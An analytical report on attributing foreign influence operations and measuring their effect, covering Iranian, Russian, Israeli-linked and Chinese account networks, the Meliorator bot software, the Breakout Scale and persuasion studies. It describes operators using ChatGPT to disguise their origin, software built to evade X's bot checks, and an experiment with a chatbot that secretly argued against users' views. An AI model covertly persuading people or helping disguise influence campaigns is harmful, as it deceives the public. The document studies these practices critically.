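Internet shutdowns in Iran offered another test, because an account run from Scotland wouldn't lose its connection during one. UK Defence Journal's *Fiona and Iran's role in the Scottish independence debate* reports that an account called "fiona" posted nothing for sixteen days from 13 June 2025, and that dozens of similar accounts stopped in the same period. The journal says the dates match an Iranian blackout "precisely", but it dates that blackout from 13 to 25 June, which is three days shorter than the account's silence.

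Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, so the operators may have stopped because of the attack rather than the blackout, though either explanation would point to Iran. A bigger problem is that some accounts stop posting on any given day. If journalists choose accounts because they went quiet during a blackout, that silence is not evidence of a link to Iran.

The next shutdown was a better test, since the UK Defence Journal already knew which accounts to watch. On 8 January 2026 the Iranian government cut off the internet during mass protests (Prakash, 2026, *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*). The journal reports that several supposedly Scottish accounts, including "fiona", stopped posting within hours. In its last message, another account, "jake", declared 8 January the day the United Kingdom "ceased to exist in the hearts of Scots". The Times reported that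 dozens of accounts stopped posting, according to The New Arab's *UK says pro-indy Scotland X accounts went silent as Iran cut net* (2026).

If one active account in twenty goes quiet in a given fortnight, the chance that six particular accounts all do so independently is about 1 in 64 million. The journal calls its sample small but doesn't give its size, so nobody can do this calculation for the real accounts. Checking how many genuine pro-independence accounts went quiet on the same night would also have helped.

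X's country labels supplied separate evidence in November 2025. The UK Defence Journal reported that the labels for every account in the sample showed an Iranian app store and a VPN connection through the Netherlands. X's labels can be wrong, but a Scot using a Dutch VPN would have no obvious reason to appear with an Iranian app store. The labels are good evidence of where the operators were, but they don't show who employed them. The journal goes further and calls them proof of an Iranian-run network.

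The accounts in Clemson's March network didn't follow the same pattern. Global Voices' *Reporting when the internet goes dark* (2026) describes another blackout that began on 28 February, hours after the first strikes, yet those accounts posted about the war after it started. Their operators may have had connections that still worked, or may have been outside Iran, so continued posting is only weak evidence against an Iranian operator.

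Angus Robertson, a minister in Scotland's pro-independence government, objected in 2025 that people were using the Iranian accounts to "smear" those who sincerely want independence. His objection is fair against anyone who uses the network to dismiss the movement, but it doesn't refute the evidence that the network exists.

### What legal powers added in the Meliorator case

Linvill and Warren had to infer from public traces who ran the accounts. The Justice Department could use private records to trace a network on X. In July 2024 it announced that it had searched 968 accounts under warrant and seized two domains, mlrtr.com and otanmail.com. The operators had registered the accounts with email addresses they created on these domains. According to CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm*, investigators traced the email addresses and phone numbers used to buy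 the domains to the lead developer of Meliorator, the software that ran the network.

The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with Dutch and Canadian agencies, explains how Meliorator worked. Operators used a control panel called Brigadir, with a program called Taras as its back end. The panel had one tab for "souls", the false identities, and another for "thoughts", the actions they could perform. An operator chose a type of person, and the software filled in the remaining details, such as location, politics and biography, before registering the account. A "thought" could make one soul or a group of them like, repost or comment on content.

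Meliorator made three kinds of account. Some had full profiles and did most of the posting. Others had almost empty profiles and mainly liked posts. A third kind used collected data to look like real people, gained followers and amplified others' posts. The accounts could answer private messages but usually avoided it. The software included ways around X's checks on automated accounts. It worked only on X, though its code mentioned Facebook and Instagram.

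AI seems to have played a fairly modest part in the network, which US officials called "AI-enhanced". The software used AI to make profile photos, and took photos and biographical details from Faker, a freely available tool. Most of the other functions described in the advisory are ordinary automation. The posts the Justice Department chose as examples were mainly videos of Vladimir Putin.

The affidavits describe roles for Russian officials that outside researchers could not have found in the posts. They allege that a deputy editor-in-chief of RT organised the software's development because the broadcaster wanted new ways to distribute its material. They also allege that in early 2023, with the Kremlin's approval and money, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, created a private intelligence organisation whose members included RT staff and had access to the bot farm. If this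 is accurate, the network was directed by the Russian state as well as aligned with it.

An affidavit is a sworn statement that an investigator gives a judge to get a warrant. The judge decides whether there is enough reason for a search and normally hears only the investigators' side. As with the indictment of the Internet Research Agency, nobody has tested these allegations at trial.

Some of these claims are easier to support than others. Registration records can tie accounts to a developer, but they can't show that the Kremlin approved anything. CyberScoop notes that the FBI cited information from an unnamed US agency for the claim that the RT editor proposed the software to his superiors. The international advisory attributes the network to affiliates of RT and doesn't mention the FSB, so the Dutch and Canadian agencies didn't endorse the full account in that document. The Justice Department's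 headline nevertheless calls the bot farm "Russian Government-Operated", without saying that this is an allegation.

### Judgements that stop short

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had a clue similar to the Meliorator domains but no warrant. Its report *We Say You Want a Revolution* describes PRISONBREAK, a network of 53 X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. About half had registered with the same unusual email domain, but X showed only the domain's first letter, so Citizen Lab couldn't identify it or find out who had bought it.

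Citizen Lab has high confidence that the network was coordinated and inauthentic. Nearly all the accounts dated from 2023, but 99.5 percent of their posts came after January 2025. The accounts posted mostly from desktop computers and roughly during working hours. Citizen Lab is more cautious about who ran them, saying the Israeli government "most likely" did, directly or through a contractor.

The main evidence for a link to a state is an AI-generated video of the Israeli air strike on Evin Prison in Tehran on 23 June 2025. One of the accounts posted it at 12.05 p.m., during the strikes, which lasted from 11.17 a.m. to 12.18 p.m. Several international news outlets took it for real. Citizen Lab thinks the operators knew about the strike beforehand, but concedes that a professional team could conceivably have made the video in the 48 minutes after the first explosion.

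Citizen Lab compared suspects using a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible culprits, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each of them, and looks for the one that fits best. All the evidence was consistent with Israel being responsible. Citizen Lab rated the likelihood that the United States was responsible as "medium-high" and that of any other government as "low". These ratings can only be read as a ranking, because two rival explanations can't both be more likely than not.

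Some of the supporting evidence is weak. Israel's foreign minister reposted the prison video, but anyone who believed it could have done the same. The accounts' working hours fit Israel, but they also fit most of the rest of the Middle East and Eastern Europe. All three hypotheses concern governments, so the comparison leaves out an Iranian exile group acting alone. Such a group would share the network's aim, though it probably wouldn't have known about an air strike in advance. Citizen Lab is right to say that it can't conclusively attribute the network.

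OpenAI claimed even less, identifying only where the operators were likely located. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), it concluded that the ChatGPT accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, the think tank that claimed real scholars as its experts, "very likely originated in Russia". As evidence, OpenAI reported that the operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any sign of this in its English. One of them also repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of posts from a group of political Telegram channels.

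OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the institute's website. One of these articles called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after its three parties' colours, and *svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so a machine probably translated the article from Russian or a related language. The phrase alone is weak evidence against the institute, because the institute said it was based in Israel, where many people speak Russian. The ChatGPT accounts are much stronger evidence, but they belong to the people promoting the institute, who may not have run it.

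Real people in Israel also appeared to have represented the institute at conferences and in submitted articles. OpenAI said it couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. They might have been partners in the operation or unaware of it, as the staff of the Social Research Center apparently were. OpenAI doesn't claim that the Russian government paid for or directed the campaign, and the institute's praise of Russia doesn't prove either.

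In *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, Jose Macias and Nico Vacca of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, studied 19 Bluesky accounts during the first month of the 2026 war. They found the accounts by browsing the site for behaviour that matched earlier descriptions of Iranian operations, including bot-like posting, rapid changes of subject and links to Iranian websites that the Justice Department had flagged. They then analysed 9,012 posts from the accounts' feeds, of which about 58 percent were the accounts' own and the rest were reposts.

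Macias and Vacca write that matching tactics "do not establish definitive Iranian attribution", and they warn against treating their findings as conclusive proof of a state-backed operation. Their method justifies that caution. The earlier descriptions they relied on included criticism of Israel and the Trump administration, and a poll they cite found that 61 percent of Americans disapproved of the war, so an angry American who posts all day could resemble the accounts they were looking for.

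Other parts of their paper are less careful. The conclusion describes a "likely pro-Iranian campaign" but then discusses what Iran "is attempting" to do. They also suggest that a cluster of Australian political hashtags may reveal an Iranian-linked campaign in Australia, but Australians use those hashtags too. They keep the 19 accounts anonymous, which protects anyone they have wrongly accused but also stops other researchers from checking their findings. They recommend that platforms use AI agents to find and remove such accounts, which would be risky if the agents relied on the same signs.

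### Contractors, denials and imitation

Investigators may identify the company that runs a network without learning who hired it. Citizen Lab mentions Team Jorge and Archimedes Group, two Israeli companies that sold covert campaigns to clients around the world and advertised ties to Israel's intelligence services. A network run by either company could leave traces that point to Israel, whether the client was the Israeli government, another government or a business.

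Different customers can also share a supplier. Citizen Lab found an openly AI-generated persona, @TelAviv_Tehran, that posted some of the same videos as PRISONBREAK. Of the accounts that had reposted one of the persona's messages, Citizen Lab could examine 83. It judged that 70 of these were selling engagement, and all 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK. One client may have been paying for both, but two clients could have used the same popular seller. Citizen Lab has only medium confidence that the persona and the network were working together, and it bases that judgment partly on the videos they had in common.

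Responses from accused governments rarely help to settle whether they ran a network. Moscow and Beijing have denied meddling, but a general denial is weak evidence because they would probably deny it whether or not they had done it. Prigozhin denied any connection with the Internet Research Agency for years before boasting that he had founded it. When CyberScoop asked RT about the Meliorator bot farm, its head of communications, Anna Belkina, said she was happy to tend her own farm of "mostly tomatoes and strawberries". She neither admitted nor disputed the allegations. A specific denial, such as a claim that a named employee had left before the software existed, would be more useful because investigators could check it.

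Microsoft warns that one country may design a campaign to look like another's. Domestic operatives can also imitate a foreign state, as some Democrats did during the 2017 special election for a US Senate seat in Alabama. Thousands of Russian-looking accounts suddenly began following the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, on Twitter, and the national media reported it. The New York Times revealed the scheme in December 2018. Its article, excerpted in Hot Air's *Secret experiment in Alabama Senate race imitated Russian tactics* (2018), quotes an internal report in which the organisers boasted of "an elaborate 'false flag' operation" to make people think that a Russian botnet was supporting Moore.

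An analyst who asked who benefited might have concluded that Russia wanted Moore to win. Analysing the followers' names and language could have made that false story look stronger. The scheme was meant to help his opponent, Doug Jones, who won by fewer than 22,000 votes out of more than a million, according to On the Media. The Times, which relied on the internal report and people familiar with the effort, judged the project probably too small to have had a significant effect (article republished by Pulse Uganda). It later uncovered a second Democratic deception in the same race, called Dry Alabama (also republished by Pulse Uganda).

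Jonathon Morgan, who took part in the first project, was chief executive of New Knowledge, which produced one of the Senate committee's two studies of the Internet Research Agency. He told the Times that the botnet ruse "does not ring a bell" and that other people had worked on the project. According to a complaint filed with the FEC, the US election regulator, he said he had created a Facebook page under false pretences and bought a small number of retweets, as personal research and without trying to affect the result. His involvement is a good reason to read his company's work sceptically, but it doesn't undermine the identification of the Internet Research Agency's accounts, because the platforms identified them.

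### Language clues after AI

Imitating foreign writers used to require someone who could write convincingly in another language. Now an operator can ask a chatbot for fluent English, or for English with the mistakes a Russian would make. Good English is no longer much evidence of a native speaker, and "Russian" mistakes are easier to fake.

Shared tools also make it riskier to connect two networks by their wording. "Olympics with the taste of blood" is good evidence partly because it is so odd. But if two unrelated operators asked the same model to translate the same Persian slogan, they might get the same odd English. Before treating a rare phrase as a link, an investigator should run the likely original through several common models to see whether they produce the same phrase.

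Clues may still remain where operators don't use AI or don't check its output. The Persian character in the hashtag probably came from a person switching keyboards. A Telegram channel whose logo was supplied by the Burke Institute's promoters described itself as an American outlet with "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", which a competent chatbot would probably have corrected. The language of the operators' prompts may now be a better clue than the language of their posts, because they have had less reason to disguise it. However, only the AI company can see the prompts.

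## Measuring reach and effect on political division

An investigator can prove that a foreign state runs a network of fake accounts without showing that the network changed anything. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, warned in a 2020 commentary that "evidence of activity is not the same as proof of effect". News reports often blur the difference by quoting the largest number available, usually a count of posts or views. There are five things to measure, and the Internet Research Agency's work on Twitter provides some evidence on each.

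| Measure | Meaning | The agency on Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Posts the operators made | 10.4 million tweets |
| Views | Times the platform displayed them | 288 million in ten weeks around the 2016 election, based on an early and incomplete list of accounts |
| Engagement | Likes, reposts and replies by real people | About 1.4 million people |
| Change in belief | Opinions that would have been different without the operation | Two studies detected none |
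| Change in behaviour | Votes, protests or other acts that would not otherwise have happened | One study looked for changed votes and detected none |

Platforms can count the first three, although bots can inflate views and likes. The last two require comparing what happened with what would have happened without the operation, which nobody can observe. SKEMA Publika's *Des cartes sans destination* (2026) argues that this comparison is the only rigorous way to assess influence. Suppose support for a new tax falls from 50 to 45 percent in a month when a network attacks it. The network may have caused the fall, or people may have found out how much they would have to pay. To tell which, a researcher needs to compare people who saw the posts with a similar group who didn't.

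### The Breakout Scale

Investigators rarely have such a group, so many instead rate how far an operation's content spread. The usual method is the six-category scale that Nimmo set out in *The Breakout Scale* in 2020, several years before he worked on OpenAI's reports. He wanted investigators to be able to compare operations as soon as they found them, using evidence that others could check.

| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
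|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Fake accounts on X that only reach one circle of activists |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | "Vague Focus", an operation with a fake news outlet and few real readers |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The promotion of the International Burke Institute |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it | "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian operation with seven invented journalists |
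| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark", the Russian operation behind the Social Research Center |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The Internet Research Agency's opposing rallies in Houston |

OpenAI assigned the ratings for categories Two to Five, and the Houston example follows from Nimmo's definition. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that few of the operations OpenAI tracks rate above categories One or Two. The two operations OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 were the first it had described as high-impact.

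A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a bigger audience. The Houston rallies drew a modest crowd, but they reached Category Six because real people turned up. If ten million people watched a video only on TikTok, and no journalist or politician picked it up, it could rank no higher than Category Two. Bogus Bylines reached Category Four with articles that, according to Johnson, often drew few comments or reactions.

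The definitions are also debatable. One of the Iranian personas posted on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, but NPR points out that it did so in a section where anyone can publish without review. That is closer to posting on social media than to fooling an editor. Middle East Monitor is a better example of an outlet the operation deceived, because it published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers.

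Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) says analysts can use the scale without measuring changes in people's behaviour, and presents this as an advantage. It makes the scale practical, but it also means that a rating doesn't show how many people changed their minds. For example, a politician who denounces a fake may move it up the scale while convincing everyone that it is false.

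The scale works worst for operations that don't try to go viral. A persona that spent a year befriending twelve members of a local group could persuade all twelve and still be rated Category One. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes measuring how well personas become part of a community, and what people hear in private conversations with AI. OpenAI acknowledged a similar gap when it rated the public posts of Vague Focus at the low end of Category Two but had too little evidence to rate the operation's attempts to deceive individuals directly.

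Low reach today may also matter less than what an operation has built. Brandt makes this argument about the Burke Institute, which OpenAI put at the low end of Category Three, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. Most posts promoting the institute got few views, but it had research papers, a "sovereignty index" and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear on it. Brandt is right that these could make later propaganda more credible, but they are evidence of what the operators could do in future, not of an effect they have already had.

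### Two studies of the Internet Research Agency's tweets

The best evidence on belief and behaviour comes from two studies that linked people's survey answers to their Twitter accounts. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, used a survey they had run for another purpose, in which the polling company YouGov questioned 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in October 2017 and again in November. All of them used Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter later gave the researchers identifiers for 4,256 Internet Research Agency accounts, which they used to find out who had interacted with one between the two surveys. Interactions included likes, retweets, follows and cases where a friend had mentioned one of the accounts.

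The main comparison was between 44 people who first interacted with the agency during that month and 1,106 who hadn't. The researchers looked for changes in six things:

- how warmly people felt towards the other party
- whether they would mind having its supporters as relatives or colleagues
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their views on ten political statements
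- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

They found no significant effect on any of them.

Forty-four is a small number of people, so the study could have missed quite a large effect. For a simple comparison of groups of size n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub>, the smallest difference that researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is about:

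$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}\ \text{standard deviations}$$

With groups of 44 and 1,106, the smallest detectable effect is 0.43 standard deviations, or almost 9 points on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation were 20 points. Bail and colleagues used a more elaborate model, so the formula is only a rough guide to what they could detect. They also ran a larger comparison, of 213 people with 1,017, using surveys from February 2016 to April 2018. Its only outcome was how liberal or conservative people called themselves, and again they found no significant effect.

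The people who interacted with the agency had little room to become more partisan. The best predictor of contact was following mostly political accounts from one's own party. Among people who had contact, the agency accounted for an average of just 0.1 percent of their likes, mentions and retweets.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) uses data from the 2016 campaign itself. YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users three times between April 2016 and the eve of the election, then asked them afterwards whether and how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed over eight months and searched them for accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign states.

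They counted any such post in a person's timeline as an exposure, which is generous because the average respondent's timeline received more than 3,000 posts a day and hardly anyone reads that many. Even so, posts from foreign operations, most of them Russian, made up only 786,634 of the 1.2 billion posts, or about one in 1,500.

One percent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the median respondent had no Russian posts, but the average was about 4 a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

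Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers before and after the campaign. They looked at eight issues, such as the border wall with Mexico, and at where people placed themselves politically. They also tested for polarisation by measuring how far apart people thought the two candidates stood. People with more Russian posts in their timelines didn't shift towards Trump's positions or see the candidates as further apart. They also didn't become more likely to vote for Trump, vote for a third party or stay at home.

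The central estimate was that the Russian posts reduced Trump's vote among Twitter users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If the posts affected nobody else, a gain of 0.78 points among users would be about 0.16 points among all adults, which is less than Trump's 0.77-point winning margin in Wisconsin.

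Neither study was an experiment, because researchers can't ethically send foreign propaganda to random voters during an election. The people with the most Russian posts in their timelines had chosen to follow accounts that shared such material. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones removes fixed differences between them, but not all differences in how their answers would have changed without the posts. Many of the most exposed people also already preferred Trump, so the tweets couldn't convert them. This helps explain why the operation might have failed, but it also makes the study weaker evidence of how the same tweets would affect undecided voters.

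### What the two studies leave open

Both studies could have missed small effects. Eady and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations on 17 of their 18 measures of opinion and polarisation. They cite a large field experiment in which targeted issue adverts shifted opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations. The Russian tweets could therefore have been many times as persuasive as those professional American adverts without the study detecting an effect. Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations would take about 157,000 people in each group, by the formula above.

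Both studies also covered only Twitter, so neither can show, for example, whether the agency's Instagram posts urging Black Americans not to vote persuaded anyone. Bail and colleagues also left out independents, who might be easier to persuade than committed partisans.

Effects that spread through other people are even harder to measure. American news outlets quoted the agency's personas as if they were ordinary citizens, so someone who never used Twitter could have read their opinions in a newspaper. A Democrat might also have seen a friend argue with a fake Republican and thought less of real Republicans as a result. Neither study measured whether the agency changed what journalists covered or what candidates said.

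*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes some contrary evidence from a working paper, which found that people changed how often they tweeted, and the tone of their tweets, after the agency contacted them. These findings were only correlations, since someone who is getting angrier about politics may both tweet more and attract more trolls.

The two studies make it unlikely that the agency's tweets had a large direct effect on the people who received them. They don't prove that the whole Russian effort in 2016 had no effect, and the researchers didn't claim this. Eady and colleagues, for example, explicitly exclude the hacking of Democratic emails from their conclusion.

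### The dispute over averages

AI companies can't run surveys like these on every network they find, so they usually report engagement. OpenAI typically writes that it found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" or that most posts got few or no likes. It reported few or no likes for most posts from an Iranian operation in August 2024. A month later, Linvill and Warren objected that nobody should judge an influence operation by its median post.

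Their evidence was the network of accounts posing mainly as Scots, which they attribute to Iran. Most of its roughly 250,000 posts got little engagement, but together they received over 1 million reposts and 3.2 million likes, an average of about 4 reposts and 13 likes per post. The most popular post got 82,000 likes and more than a million views.

Linvill and Warren are right that a median can hide a widely seen post. If nine posts get no likes and the tenth gets 10,000, the median is zero, but thousands of people have seen the tenth. Operators lose very little when a post fails, especially if AI wrote it. OpenAI has sometimes given fuller figures. For the Russian operation "Stop News", it reported an average of 5,100 views across 50 YouTube videos and listed the operation's most and least viewed TikTok videos.

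Large totals can mislead too. Linvill and Warren say that the network accounted for at least 4 percent of the discussion of Scottish independence on X in early 2024. They divided the network's posts and reposts by the total number of posts containing the relevant words, which was just over 520,000. The figure measures how much the operators posted, so it would be the same even if nobody in Scotland had read the posts. They also point out that the network's share was four to five times that of the Scottish National Party's official account, but this compares dozens of accounts with one.

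They judge that the likes and reposts came from real people, partly because engagement grew gradually with the network. Even if they are right, people may have liked the posts because they already agreed. Posts on independence and British politics did much better than posts on Gaza, which got almost no engagement in some weeks. If Iran's main aim was to turn Britons against Israel, the total of 3.2 million likes overstates the network's success.

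A useful report would give the total, the median and the top few posts, along with the number of people responding who appear to be genuine. OpenAI's usual wording tends to understate the reach of a network with a few big successes. Clemson's totals show that the Scottish personas found an audience, but not that they changed anyone's view of independence.

### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can measure changes in belief directly, because researchers decide who sees the material. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, showed Americans either real foreign propaganda or articles by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and could be as persuasive as the originals when a person edited the instructions or picked the best results. Wack and colleagues found similar results with articles from DCWeekly, the Russia-linked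 site.

Later experiments mostly tested conversations with chatbots. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) measured support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. Talking to a chatbot that argued for this raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later. A short video of a human advocate had about the same effect.

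Chatbots seem to persuade mainly when they are told to. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people who discussed a topic with a model were 3.5 points more likely than others to end up on its side. Models instructed to argue a position accounted for that shift, and models that only discussed the topic had no detectable effect. People may also act on what a chatbot tells them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, in experiments that included petitions. That matters because people who change their stated opinion don't always change what they do.

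All these results depend on getting people's attention, and researchers usually pay participants for it. In a survey, people read the whole article because that is the task, but on X the same people might scroll past the headline or see a reply saying that the story is false. Many experiments also measure opinions immediately. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models from four companies, measured people's views straight after the conversation.

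A rough calculation shows how much attention matters. Suppose that an article lastingly changes the minds of 5 in every 100 people who read it. In a state with 5 million voters, a platform shows it to 2 percent of them, and one in ten of those reads it. The article then changes 500 minds:

$$5{,}000{,}000\times0.02\times0.10\times0.05=500$$

The true figure would probably be lower, because the people who choose to read propaganda often agree with it already.

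The 2025 framework study estimated that winning a vote by chatbot costs $53. This covers about twenty conversations at $2.64 each and assumes that they work as well as they did in the survey. A troll farm could win votes at that cost only if it could get voters to talk to its chatbot.

The newest experiment, from November 2026, is closer to ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

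The secret chatbot had little effect, though there had been good reasons to expect it to do better than chatbots in surveys. People knew it well, and it could return to the subject over eight weeks. The small effect may be because people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, which would have given it few chances to argue. The result is still good evidence against assuming that large effects in a survey will carry over to everyday use.

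These experiments tested chatbots, however. None tested whether a network of fake people can make an opinion seem normal by appearing to share it, which is what the researchers who warn about AI swarms fear most. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

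### Effects that likes don't count

A false story can spread through institutions even if few people like posts about it. In one of the Russian operations that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War.

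The operators sometimes exaggerated in reports to their superiors, but outside evidence supports this story. NPR reports that a Peruvian outlet, Extra, covered one such event at a school. A Polish news report then picked it up, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

Counting likes on the operators' own posts would have missed all of this. But the known effects are limited to a school event, some news coverage and a politician's suggestion. The operators said they had fooled several schools, but Extra's report confirms only one event. The published account doesn't show that Poland changed its policy, or that the politician had a more favorable view of Ukraine beforehand.

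The same Russian group also made fake audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, one featured a supposed employee of the state water company saying that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. Johnson treats denials and fact-checks as signs that a story has reached a wide audience. They are reasonable evidence that it reached officials or journalists, but some operators seek them out, as Matryoshka does by emailing its fakes to newsrooms.

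The fake video accusing James Talarico appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other researchers linked it to the Russian operation Storm-1516. X counts views rather than people, and Russian operators have used bots to inflate view counts on other fabricated videos, so the real audience could have been much smaller.

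The next morning NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention the claim. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to a data void, a period when a new claim is online but reliable reporting about it isn't. It isn't clear whether Storm-1516 was trying to influence chatbots or benefited by accident.

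A voter might trust an answer from Google more than a stranger's post, so this could be a serious problem. NewsGuard's test shows the answers the tools gave, but it doesn't measure how many people asked. Google and Microsoft could count how often users asked about Talarico that day and how often they got the false answer. Without those numbers, nobody outside the companies can say how many people the chatbots misled.

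### What the intelligence agencies have found

US intelligence agencies completed a classified assessment of the 2024 election in 2025 but had not published it as of September 2026. According to Matishak, anonymous sources familiar with the assessment said it found no evidence of successful foreign interference. They also said Russia ran the most significant influence campaign, which aimed to help Trump and hurt Kamala Harris.

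The finding doesn't mean that the influence campaigns failed, though people often quote it that way. The agencies mainly study what foreign governments intend and do, and don't usually measure American opinion. In their January 2017 assessment of the 2016 election, they said they had not assessed whether Russia's activities affected the outcome.

A month after the 2026 midterms, the agencies had published no finding on whether foreign campaigns affected them. Officials had told congressional staff in September that more groups were running such campaigns because AI tools were widely available. One was Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese militia. The officials planned two more classified reports before the vote but no further public warnings. In 2024, the agencies had sometimes issued more than one public warning a week.

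### Whether believing in bots does harm

Foreign operations might do more damage through their reputation than through their posts. If people think bots are everywhere, they may stop believing that their opponents are real people or that elections are fair. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's social media campaign may have had its biggest effect by making Americans believe it had worked. They argue that speculation about Russia made some Americans doubt that Trump had won legitimately in 2016, and that this distrust may have made others more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020.

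It is plausible that news about Russian trolls reduced trust, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the rest of their study. They measured exposure to tweets and changes in opinion, but not the effect of the news coverage. For that they cite mainly newspaper articles and a law journal, which show that people questioned the 2016 result but not how much of their doubt came from stories about bots. Trump has also told Americans since 2016 that their election system is broken, and his supporters had little reason to conclude that from stories about Russia helping him.

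Researchers could test whether alarming headlines about foreign bots reduce trust by randomly showing people either such a headline or the same news with figures for how few people responded, then asking how much they trust elections and other users. If the alarming version reduced trust, that would be a reason to report reach more carefully, but not to keep operations secret, because voters who hear nothing from officials can still hear about bots from politicians and companies with something to gain.

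## A 2026 claim about Chinese accounts, checked from start to finish

In 2026, investors, members of Congress and eventually President Trump blamed China for Americans' growing opposition to AI data centres. One version of this accusation, that Chinese bots on social media fuelled the opposition, is specific enough to check.

On 10 June OpenAI reported that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts. One, which it called the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, produced comments and pictures blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills. The other, "Tech and Tariffs", mostly attacked American trade and technology policy. On 27 August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. Darren Linvill then looked for those 200, and Business Insider published his results the next day. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the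 data centre backlash. A researcher checked* repeats them, including his description of the episode as a "non-story".

OpenAI and X were probably describing the same operation. Linvill noticed that some of the posts X showed had already appeared in OpenAI's report, and X's complaint about attempts to "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI" repeats OpenAI's wording. A reader who saw a headline in June and another in August could easily have counted one campaign twice.

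### Whether the accounts were fake and acting together

OpenAI has the best evidence of deception because it could read the operators' instructions to ChatGPT. They asked for comments that posed as Americans of various backgrounds. They also had ChatGPT polish work reports about building believable everyday personas, keeping backup accounts, and having accounts interact to make engagement look natural. A real person complaining about an electricity bill wouldn't need to do this. But OpenAI doesn't say how many X accounts or posts it connected to the campaign.

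Linvill noticed an obscure hashtag, #capacityauction, in X's screenshots and searched for it in a Clemson database of suspended accounts. A capacity auction is how a grid operator pays power stations to be available in a future year. Several posts linked to local news about an auction in which the price had hit its permitted maximum. It was held by PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, from at least 59 accounts. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

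Dozens of accounts that start posting about a wholesale electricity auction within a few days and then vanish look organised, but the hashtag alone wouldn't prove it. The database holds only suspended accounts, so it can't show how many energy traders and local reporters used the same hashtag that month. The figures also don't quite agree, because 59 accounts posting at least twice would have produced at least 118 posts. Some of the posts may have lacked the hashtag, but TNW couldn't check because it hadn't seen Linvill's spreadsheet.

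X's larger number is much harder to assess. In the fullest version of its statement, in the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*, X called the accounts "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts involved in influence operations". It didn't name any accounts or operators, explain the connection to China, or give figures for reach. It also didn't say what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

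The 200 accounts are 0.1 percent of the farm. DiResta asks whether they were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a much larger spam operation. A farm that split its accounts evenly among a thousand subjects would have 200 on each, so the figure doesn't show that anyone singled out data centres. X could answer her question by releasing the accounts' posts, as Twitter often did with networks it removed.

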